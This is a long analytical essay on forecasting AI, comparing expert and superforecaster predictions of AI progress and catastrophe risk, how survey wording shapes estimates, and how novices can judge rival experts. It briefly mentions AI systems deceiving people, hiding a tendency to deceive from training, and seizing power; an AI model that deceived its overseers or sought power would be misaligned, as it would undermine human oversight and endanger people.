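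Experts in fields other than AI can also misjudge what AI will do in their own field. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and specialists in biology and biosecurity predicted when AI would match a team of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by the spring of 2025. Knowing virology helps someone judge how hard the test is, but not how quickly language models are improving.

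Mathematics provided a bigger surprise. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks the same people about the future of AI. In August and September 2025, it asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

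In November 2026, about fourteen months after the survey closed, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Armstrong and colleagues had once used it as an example of progress whose timing nobody could predict.

Experts and superforecasters made such similar forecasts that the proof is only weak evidence about which group was more accurate. It is much stronger evidence about which experts were more accurate, because a quarter of them had given at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter had given 10% or less. The outcome favours the first quarter over the second by at least five to one.

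The optimists had pointed to AI's Olympiad medals and its rising scores on hard mathematics tests. Many sceptics replied that a Millennium problem requires new concepts, which they thought existing kinds of AI could not produce. One mathematician observed that Olympiad problems take talented students an afternoon, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career and remain unsolved. This was true, but it did not show that AI would fail, just as Newcomb's correct point that flight becomes harder as machines get larger did not show that flight was impossible.

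Some forecasters had a better excuse for their low forecasts. The prize rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award, so several thought the 2027 deadline was almost impossible to meet, however good AI became. If the question depends on the award, a proof from November 2026 is too late for 2027 but not for 2030.

### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the "time horizon", a measure of AI ability published by the testing organisation METR. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve showing how an AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. An 80% time horizon of three hours means that, according to the curve, the AI should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of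 Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four-fifths of the rise the experts expected by the end of the year had already happened.

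In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities have become harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

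That working week can't be compared directly with the panel's forecasts, because METR's headline figures usually refer to a 50% success rate and the panel forecast the 80% horizon. But METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months after May, it would have passed 3.5 hours within weeks and eight hours by about October 2026. The median superforecaster had expected eight hours in 2028 and the median expert in 2030. This is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, but it suggests that both groups were again too cautious.

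A specialist who knew the trend well was also too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a January 2026 forecast of METR's 50% horizon. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who later joined METR, raised this to 24 hours because progress seemed to be speeding up, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. If the working week in November meant about 40 hours at a 50% success rate, extending the old trend would have predicted only about half that.

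METR's figures are imprecise. It estimated one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and warned in May that anything above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, although it barely affects the doubling time. The difference between the experts' 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5 is therefore too small to be meaningful.

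The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

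A larger problem is that METR's older tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can check. In the November update, METR also asked AI models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the resulting tests useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark figures with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. One outside reconstruction put the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real research work at OpenAI and 177 times the horizon at Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Some of the difference may come from the tasks staff chose, a few of which may have been impossible for anyone. A forecaster can still be badly wrong about benchmark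 scores and much less wrong about how soon AI will replace researchers. Real work is also closer than benchmarks to what the two sides in the 2023 study disagreed about.

By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did. They expected AI to reach the eight-hour mark earlier, and their median year for AI that surpasses nearly all professionals at mental work was 2047, against 2050 for the experts. The panel also rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters, who were selected partly for how well they change their minds, moved almost twice as far. Their errors in 2022 are therefore a poor reason to discount their current forecasts of AI progress.

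### What the 2030 questions will test

The tournament's next large set of questions is due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, which is very weak evidence that they are more accurate. Either result will also depend on one person's opinion.

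Other questions concern the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research and development, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. Another covers the proportion of people in the OECD's mostly rich member countries who are working or looking for work. The economic questions are especially useful because they measure AI's effects outside tests, but the answers may be hard to interpret, since recessions and ageing populations also affect employment.

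The climate questions cover global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, direct carbon capture, and the share of electricity from wind and sun. The answers on hydrogen and carbon capture will show whether the progress experts expected is only arriving later than they predicted. The remaining questions include whether anyone uses a nuclear weapon and causes significant casualties, and how many international health emergencies kill at least 10,000 people. Both groups expected about two such emergencies by 2030.

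The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on extinction from those who don't. With more AI questions answered, it could test accuracy on AI and on climate technology separately.

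## How much do AI risk estimates depend on which experts are asked, and how?

The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Researchers have since asked related questions of thousands of people who had published AI papers, a mixed panel of scientists, company staff, economists and policy researchers, and specialists in AI risk. The headline estimates range from 2% to more than 20%. The surveys differ in whom they asked and also in what they asked about, which ranges from an accident that kills 50 people to the end of humanity.

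### Three definitions of an expert

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, counts as an expert anyone who has recently published at a leading AI conference or in a leading journal. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors from six such venues, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but Grace's *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the method, lists those results as "coming soon".

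The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, looks for people at the top of several professions. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

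For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) wanted people who know about harm from AI. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The researchers found 272 such people in 37 countries through direct invitations, referrals from colleagues and a self-nomination form. They ran a Delphi study, which surveys the same people several times and shows them everyone's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

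Each method could attract people who are already worried. Only about 15% of the authors AI Impacts contacted took part, and critics suspect that the most worried were the most likely to reply. Grace has good evidence against this. The invitation gave the subject only as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, and most respondents were offered $50. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. People who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as the whole sample. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey because they feared it.

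But this defence of the sample also weakens the case for deferring to it. If AI researchers who have hardly considered the question give the same median as everyone else, the 5% probably reflects little special knowledge. It may be what technically educated people tend to say about a danger they think unlikely but can't rule out. Grace makes the more modest claim that the survey disproves the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried.

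Selection can also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than others to answer the AI Impacts survey, and those who answered gave higher estimates of the danger.

The choice of respondents might have a large effect on risk estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a Harvard event on AI existential risk. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers had given 5% on almost the same question in 2023. The comparison is rough, because the Harvard survey added a word to the question, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and took place after more than two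 further years of AI progress. But those changes alone seem unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

A LEAP member's profession seems to matter much less, at least for forecasts of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each pair of professions on each relevant question in the first three surveys and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists, nor were company staff noticeably more excited. But those surveys did not ask about catastrophe.

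### What each study counted as a disaster

| Study | Outcome | Deadline | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | none | median 5% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | median 12% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
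| LEAP, 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | median 62% |
| Delphi study, 2025 | more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or social harm on a similar scale | 2030 | mean above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The outcome in the AI Impacts survey is both narrower and broader than the tournament's definition of catastrophe. It excludes a war that killed a fifth of humanity if the survivors recovered, but includes a future in which everyone lived and machines permanently held all the power. Some respondents wrote that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind, so reporting the 5% as a risk of extinction is misleading.

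The Delphi figures look the most alarming, but the study counts smaller events as catastrophes. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were, the specialists put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, 21% from cyberattacks and weapons, and 18% from the concentration of power. The study's threshold for deaths is about 800 times lower than the tournament's. Its threshold for financial loss is $100 billion, the same figure LEAP uses for a "smaller-scale" disaster, so a single costly cyberattack could count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but a lesser event in LEAP.

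LEAP's question about smaller disasters allows a rough comparison with the Delphi specialists over a similar period. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and a 25% chance that, if it happened, it would happen by 2031. Multiplied together, these give about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi specialists gave each of 18 separate risks more than a 10% chance, so they seem more worried than LEAP's experts, although they were also counting harm to such things as democracy and privacy.

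Nobody can add the 18 risks together. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If the risks were largely the same event under different names, the chance of at least one occurring could be little more than the 21.5% for the highest-rated risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined probability and warn readers not to infer that it is high.

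The answer format may also have raised the specialists' figures. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and someone with no idea would probably put 20 points on each, including catastrophic. The study also reports averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. On one of the AI Impacts questions, the median was 5% but the average was 16.2%.

Each specialist rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject, and that forecasters with a track record might give better-calibrated probabilities. Saeri and colleagues preferred specialists because a generalist would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. The specialists' ability to distinguish the risks is a good reason to use their ranking, but a weaker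 reason to trust their percentages.

Even the ranking depended on the question. Relying too much on AI came eighth when all the specialists chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, but twentieth when the risks were ranked by the severity ratings of those who knew the subject.

The specialists also estimated each risk on the assumption that organisations and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions. The estimate for dangerous capabilities then fell from 21.5% to about 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%. The researchers did not define the precautions, so each person may have imagined different ones. The size of the drop still suggests that the estimates depend in large part on how the specialists expect people to respond to AI.

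### Has the gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed?

LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 used the tournament's definition of catastrophe but asked for separate estimates under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

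| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the 10% for rapid progress is below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular rate of progress. The superforecasters' 2022 figure of 2.13% is within the range that LEAP's experts now give. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that LEAP's experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause if AI progress is rapid, between the 20% from all the tournament's experts and the 9% from its superforecasters.

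The tournament and LEAP asked different people, so their results don't show that experts have become less worried. The tournament's AI experts had volunteered for months of argument about extinction, whereas LEAP includes many economists and policy researchers. LEAP's members also spend much less time on their answers, and they did not have to defend their views to superforecasters first. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts took a median of 44 minutes per survey in the first three surveys.

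The institute's summary of the 2026 results gives catastrophe medians only for experts, so it does not show whether superforecasters have moved closer to the experts' view. On the smaller disaster, superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts, at 70% compared with 62%. The public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought the most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

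We can learn little about the old disagreement from the superforecasters' 70%. A tenth of humanity is roughly 800 million people, 16 million times the 50 deaths in this question. A forecaster who relies on base rates can start from the many industrial and transport accidents that have killed 50 people, but has no past cases of a catastrophe caused by a machine. Someone can therefore think a deadly AI accident is likely and still think mass extinction is very unlikely.

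People can expect an accident and still be optimistic about AI in general. In LEAP's previous survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

The two groups now largely agree on the speed of progress. Both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and their median dates were three years apart. They also agreed on one question about politics, giving a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

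The survey after the 2022 tournament showed that people can agree on how fast AI will progress but disagree about catastrophe. In 2026, LEAP's forecasters still disagreed over whether a disaster could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules before one grew that large.

### Do people worry more once they know the arguments?

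Field found that people who knew the safety concepts worried more about AI, and the reason for this link affects how to read all these surveys. If the arguments for AI risk persuade people, a survey of AI authors will understate the risk, because many of them have never met those arguments. But a survey of specialists will overstate it if people seek out the arguments because they are already worried.

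The differences were sometimes large. Only 15% of people who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Those who knew about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that future AI will be a tool without goals, at 29% compared with 41%. But the correlation between knowing that concept and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity with it accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (the square of the correlation).

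Field's survey also included a small experiment relevant to the two explanations. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. If respondents were sceptical mainly because they had never heard the case for concern, the warnings should have changed some minds. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but the differences between the passages were too small to distinguish from chance.

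This is only weak evidence against the idea that ignorance explains the scepticism, because the passages took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. People who come to understand an argument over several months may react differently from people who read an extract. A better test would be to teach the concepts properly to a random half of a large group of AI researchers and compare the two halves a year later.

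### How wording changes the answer

The same survey can give readers opposite impressions of what AI experts think, depending on which result a journalist quotes. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

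Answers to policy questions are even less direct evidence of how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that view whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or 20%, depending on how much risk they find acceptable and what would be lost by slowing down.

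AI Impacts tests the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. One group gave a median 5% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similar loss of power. Another gave a median 10% chance that this will happen because people can't control advanced AI. The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine.

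Wording has an even larger effect on dates. One group of respondents estimated when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first, but respondents put it 69 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think of more obstacles.

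Respondents also gave later dates when they had to give a probability for a set year than when they had to give a year for a set probability. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 34 years away with the first method and 17 with the second. This matters for estimates of catastrophe because LEAP's experts think the risk by 2100 is five times higher if progress is rapid. An AI researcher thinking of 2047 will probably give a higher figure than one thinking of 2116, and the questionnaire may determine which date a researcher thinks of.

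The largest known effect came from a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament. Some respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given in the ordinary way, a drop that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

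Grace doubts that AI researchers reacted in the same way, though if they did, their 5% would mean almost nothing. Someone whose real estimate is one in a million and who feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a misreported tiny number. Those who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures, although they had had more time to notice such a mistake.

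These are good reasons to think most researchers meant roughly what they wrote, but their percentages could still be wrong. The public's low answers may be no more accurate. The lightning example could have drawn people towards tiny numbers, just as asking for a percentage could draw them towards whole numbers. The experiment changed the examples and the answer format together, so it can't show which mattered more. It does show that when people have no settled view on extinction, their average answer can depend almost entirely on how the question is asked.

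Careful researchers can also misread their own questions. LEAP's 2% and 10% apply to particular scenarios, so calculating a single figure for catastrophe requires knowing how likely the experts think each scenario is. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute seemed to provide part of that information when it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

Readers of *Introducing LEAP* noticed that the survey had not asked for that probability. It had asked what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario matched reality best. The two can be very different. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 75% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is

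0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 10% = 23%

A second expert gives rapid progress only a 5% chance but trusts the panel less, expecting 80% to choose it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't:

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

Both would answer 23%, though one thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the other does. The institute corrected its report. One advantage of the original question is that readers can check the answers against the panel's vote in 2030. But they can't use them to decide how to weight the 2% and the 10%, and some respondents may have misread the question the same way as the people who wrote it.

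## How can a non-expert tell which claimant to trust?

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how someone who knows no medicine could tell a real doctor from an impostor. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) considers a harder version of the problem, in which a novice has to decide which of two apparent experts to believe when they contradict each other. He suggests five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

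Someone reading about AI catastrophe has at least four groups to choose between: AI developers, safety researchers, academic AI researchers and superforecasters. The groups overlap, and none is unanimous.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* recommends that novices give up assessing rival experts, because their attempts won't reliably lead to a better justified belief. For AI, this is only partly right. Goldman's five kinds of evidence can't give a novice the true probability of catastrophe, but they can reveal that someone is talking about a subject they don't know, or that a hundred opinions are little better evidence than one.

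### Following the arguments

Goldman divides experts' statements into esoteric ones, which only an expert can check, and exoteric ones, which anyone can. For example, only an expert can tell whether a training method removes an AI system's tendency to deceive or just teaches the system to hide it, but anyone can check whether a company has published the test results it cites. Most of the statements that matter are esoteric, and a novice will also struggle to judge how strongly they support the conclusion.

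A novice can still watch how the experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not proof, that the first knows more. He puts much less trust in quick, fluent replies, because a well-coached witness can produce them too.

A developer who dismisses AI risk without having heard of instrumental convergence does badly on this test, and Field's survey suggests there are many such developers. So does a superforecaster who rejects an argument only because of who made it, as one did with Toby Ord's book in the 2022 tournament, or a safety researcher who explains how an AI system might seize power but not why governments and armies would fail to stop it. But both sides in the 2023 study understood each other's case well, so this test would hardly have separated them. Watching a debate is more useful for ruling out weak representatives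 of a view than for choosing between strong ones.

Goldman also distinguishes people who know the answers in a field from experts in a weak sense, who know only the state of the debate, meaning the evidence and what leading researchers make of it. Nobody has shown that they know how likely an AI catastrophe is, so safety researchers and the best-informed sceptics are experts on that question only in the weak sense. A novice can rely on them to explain the arguments and the standard replies, but their probability estimates deserve less trust.

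### When does agreement count?

Hundreds of signatures on a warning add no evidence beyond one person's warning if the other signers believe whatever that person believes. Goldman's example is a guru with a thousand such followers. Someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing them.

He shows this with probability theory. Suppose X and Y both say that a danger is real. A novice who hears them should multiply the odds that it is real by

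[P(X says so | real) ÷ P(X says so | not real)] × [P(Y says so | X says so, real) ÷ P(Y says so | X says so, not real)]

If Y always repeats X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y repeats only 40% of X's opinions but is equally likely to repeat true and false ones.

Suppose each of five experts is twice as likely to warn of a real danger as of an imaginary one. If they judge independently, their five warnings multiply the odds that the danger is real by 2⁵, or 32, and a novice who started at even odds should be 97% confident. If four of them copied the fifth, the warnings multiply the odds by only 2, and the novice should be 67% confident.

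Experts' agreement can count even if they don't work in isolation. Expert Y may hear expert X's reasons, look for flaws that X missed, find none and agree. Y would have been less likely to agree if X had been wrong, which is all the formula requires. Goldman thinks scientists often check one another in this way, but he doesn't think a novice can assume it. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

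Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his reply with a weather forecaster. People who repeat the forecast may know nothing about the weather but be good at judging forecasters. If so, their decision to follow this one is evidence that the forecaster is reliable.

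Coady is right about such followers, but the evidence they add is limited. Suppose a novice thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. If rain and no rain seemed equally likely beforehand, a forecast of rain should make the novice 70% confident of rain. Now suppose a follower repeats the forecast, and the novice knows that this follower believes 80% of good forecasters and 20% of guessers. The novice's confidence should rise to 82%. But no number of followers can raise it above 90%, because they can show only that the forecaster is good, and good forecasters are wrong 10% of the time. Independent forecasters who agreed could raise it further. If most people who sign a warning about AI do so because they trust Geoffrey Hinton, their signatures are evidence that he deserves trust, but they can't make the warning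 more reliable than he is.

People's beliefs can also depend on one another without anyone copying. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two ways of telling a chicken's sex, one by how it moves its head and one by how it struts. Each is right 90% of the time. Dawn uses the head method and judges a chicken female, while millions of people use the strut method and judge it male. If everyone applies their method perfectly, one of the methods must be wrong about this chicken. A bystander has no way to tell which, so they should put the chance that it is male at 50%, even though far more people judged it male.

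Barnett concludes that a second opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the first. Superforecasters often start from base rates and distrust long chains of argument. In the 2022 tournament they were better than the experts at predicting one another's estimates, which suggests that their agreement is worth much less than 89 independent judgements. Safety researchers who all begin with instrumental convergence have the same problem. Real people apply a method less consistently than Barnett's chicken-sexers, so combining their answers removes some of the mistakes they make in applying it, but not mistakes in the method itself.

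Academic AI researchers probably form their opinions more independently than developers at one company, since thousands of them work on different problems at different institutions. But combining independent opinions helps only if each is at least slightly better than a guess, and the median of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI authors may reflect little special knowledge. Developers at one company see the same internal results and talk to the same colleagues. Their agreement is stronger evidence when an outside group has tested the same system and found the same thing.

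### What do credentials certify?

Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement. A university awards a degree when its examiners believe a student has mastered the basics of the field, so a novice who trusts the degree is trusting the examiners. A degree in computer science, philosophy or economics certifies only a grasp of that field's basics. No examiner can certify skill at forecasting AI catastrophe, because nobody knows which forecasts are correct.

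Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, suggest looking at experience instead of certificates. They distinguish contributory expertise, enough to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do it. They drew the distinction from their own experience as sociologists. Someone who studies physicists may learn to talk with them about gravitational waves without being able to detect one.

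Collins and Evans's main example is a dispute between sheep farmers and government scientists in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated hill farms there. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how their sheep grazed and how rainwater behaved on the hills, and they had farmed near a nuclear plant for decades. The scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans argue that the farmers had contributory expertise, in some respects more than the scientists had, but lacked the interactional expertise to get a hearing. AIDS activists in San Francisco did get a hearing, after they learned the language of the researchers running drug trials.

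Credentials can make people seem more expert than they are. Collins and Evans see no reason to give scientists special authority on technical questions outside their own specialism, and would count them as members of the public on those questions. They found that people just outside a specialism tend to be more certain about it than the specialists, because they hear a simplified account that leaves out most of the doubts. A physicist who is confident that AI is dangerous, or that it is safe, may be relying on such an account.

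Applied to AI, the distinction gives roughly this picture:

| Group | Can usually contribute to | Can usually only discuss |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | building and training the most advanced systems | epidemics, war, economics, government |
| Safety researchers | testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour; arguments about how AI could go wrong | epidemics, war, economics, government |
| Academic AI researchers | their own branch of AI | the largest commercial systems, unless they work with them |
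| Superforecasters | estimating probabilities on short-range questions | machine learning |

Every row has exceptions, and some members of each group could not even hold the conversation. But the table suggests that building AI does not make someone an expert on its social effects, although it does provide knowledge that anyone forecasting those effects will need.

Collins and Evans argue that because the outcome of global warming depends partly on what people decide to do, its technical experts should include people who study politics and policy as well as the climate. An AI catastrophe would also depend on people's decisions, such as whether governments restrict dangerous systems and whether companies put AI in charge of critical infrastructure.

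Even the best builders of a technology can misjudge how society will use it. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. A decade later hospitals were still hiring radiologists. Hinton knew as much as anyone about how neural networks recognise images, but the number of radiologists also depends on hospitals, regulators and patients.

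In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) says that experts trespass when they pass judgement in another field where they lack the evidence or the skills. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Researchers tested this and found that the vitamin did not have the effects he claimed.

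Ballantyne thinks trespassing is also common among careful researchers, because many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. He gives the example of the extinction of the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe also draws on several fields, so anyone who gives a single figure for it is probably trespassing in at least one of them.

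Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. A developer might say this of political science, or a superforecaster of arguments about AI systems' goals. This is sometimes true, as it is of astrology, but he warns that it is much easier to call a field worthless than to know that it is. Another is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter, but a trespasser who claims this has to explain why well-informed people still disagree.

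Superforecasters are most likely to use the remaining defence, that their skills transfer from one field to another. Ballantyne describes an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, in which boys shot at an underwater target. Light bends at the surface, so the target was not where it seemed to be. When the experimenters changed the depth, boys who had first learned how light bends adjusted their aim faster than boys who had only practised. They could transfer what they had learned because the same principle applied at both depths.

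Some of what superforecasters know should transfer in the same way, since the rules of probability are the same for elections and for AI. It is less clear whether their sense of how fast the world changes transfers. Ballantyne adds that someone whose skills transfer completely still lacks the other field's evidence. A superforecaster can learn much of the published evidence on AI in a few months, but the 2022 tournament allowed little time for this because participants also had to cover nuclear war, pathogens and other dangers.

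Trespassers who have no good defence can either learn the other field or claim less. Ballantyne allows them to make conditional claims. An epidemiologist can estimate how many people would die if someone released a particular virus, without judging whether AI could help to design it. An AI researcher can judge whether AI could help, without estimating how far the virus would spread. A novice has more reason to trust each of them on those claims than on an overall probability of catastrophe. The advice to claim less doesn't favour low estimates of risk, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is claiming to know as much as someone who puts it at 99.9%.

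Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects to Ballantyne's argument by asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. A computer scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated is trespassing if the relevant field is AI safety, but if the field is computer science, the trespassers are the philosophers who warn of the danger. Each side can therefore exclude the other by choosing the boundary. Levy and Varley's *Mind the guardrails* offers a test that depends less on the boundary. They think trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided that the trespasser knows which experts to defer to and takes their opinions and debates very seriously. A novice can check some of this by seeing whether a newcomer to AI safety describes the specialists' arguments in terms they would accept.

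### Money and careers

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs as evidence that interests affect conclusions. Of the reports funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may choose to fund research on their most promising drugs, so the difference doesn't prove that their researchers were biased. But a novice who knew nothing else would be right to trust the non-profit research more.

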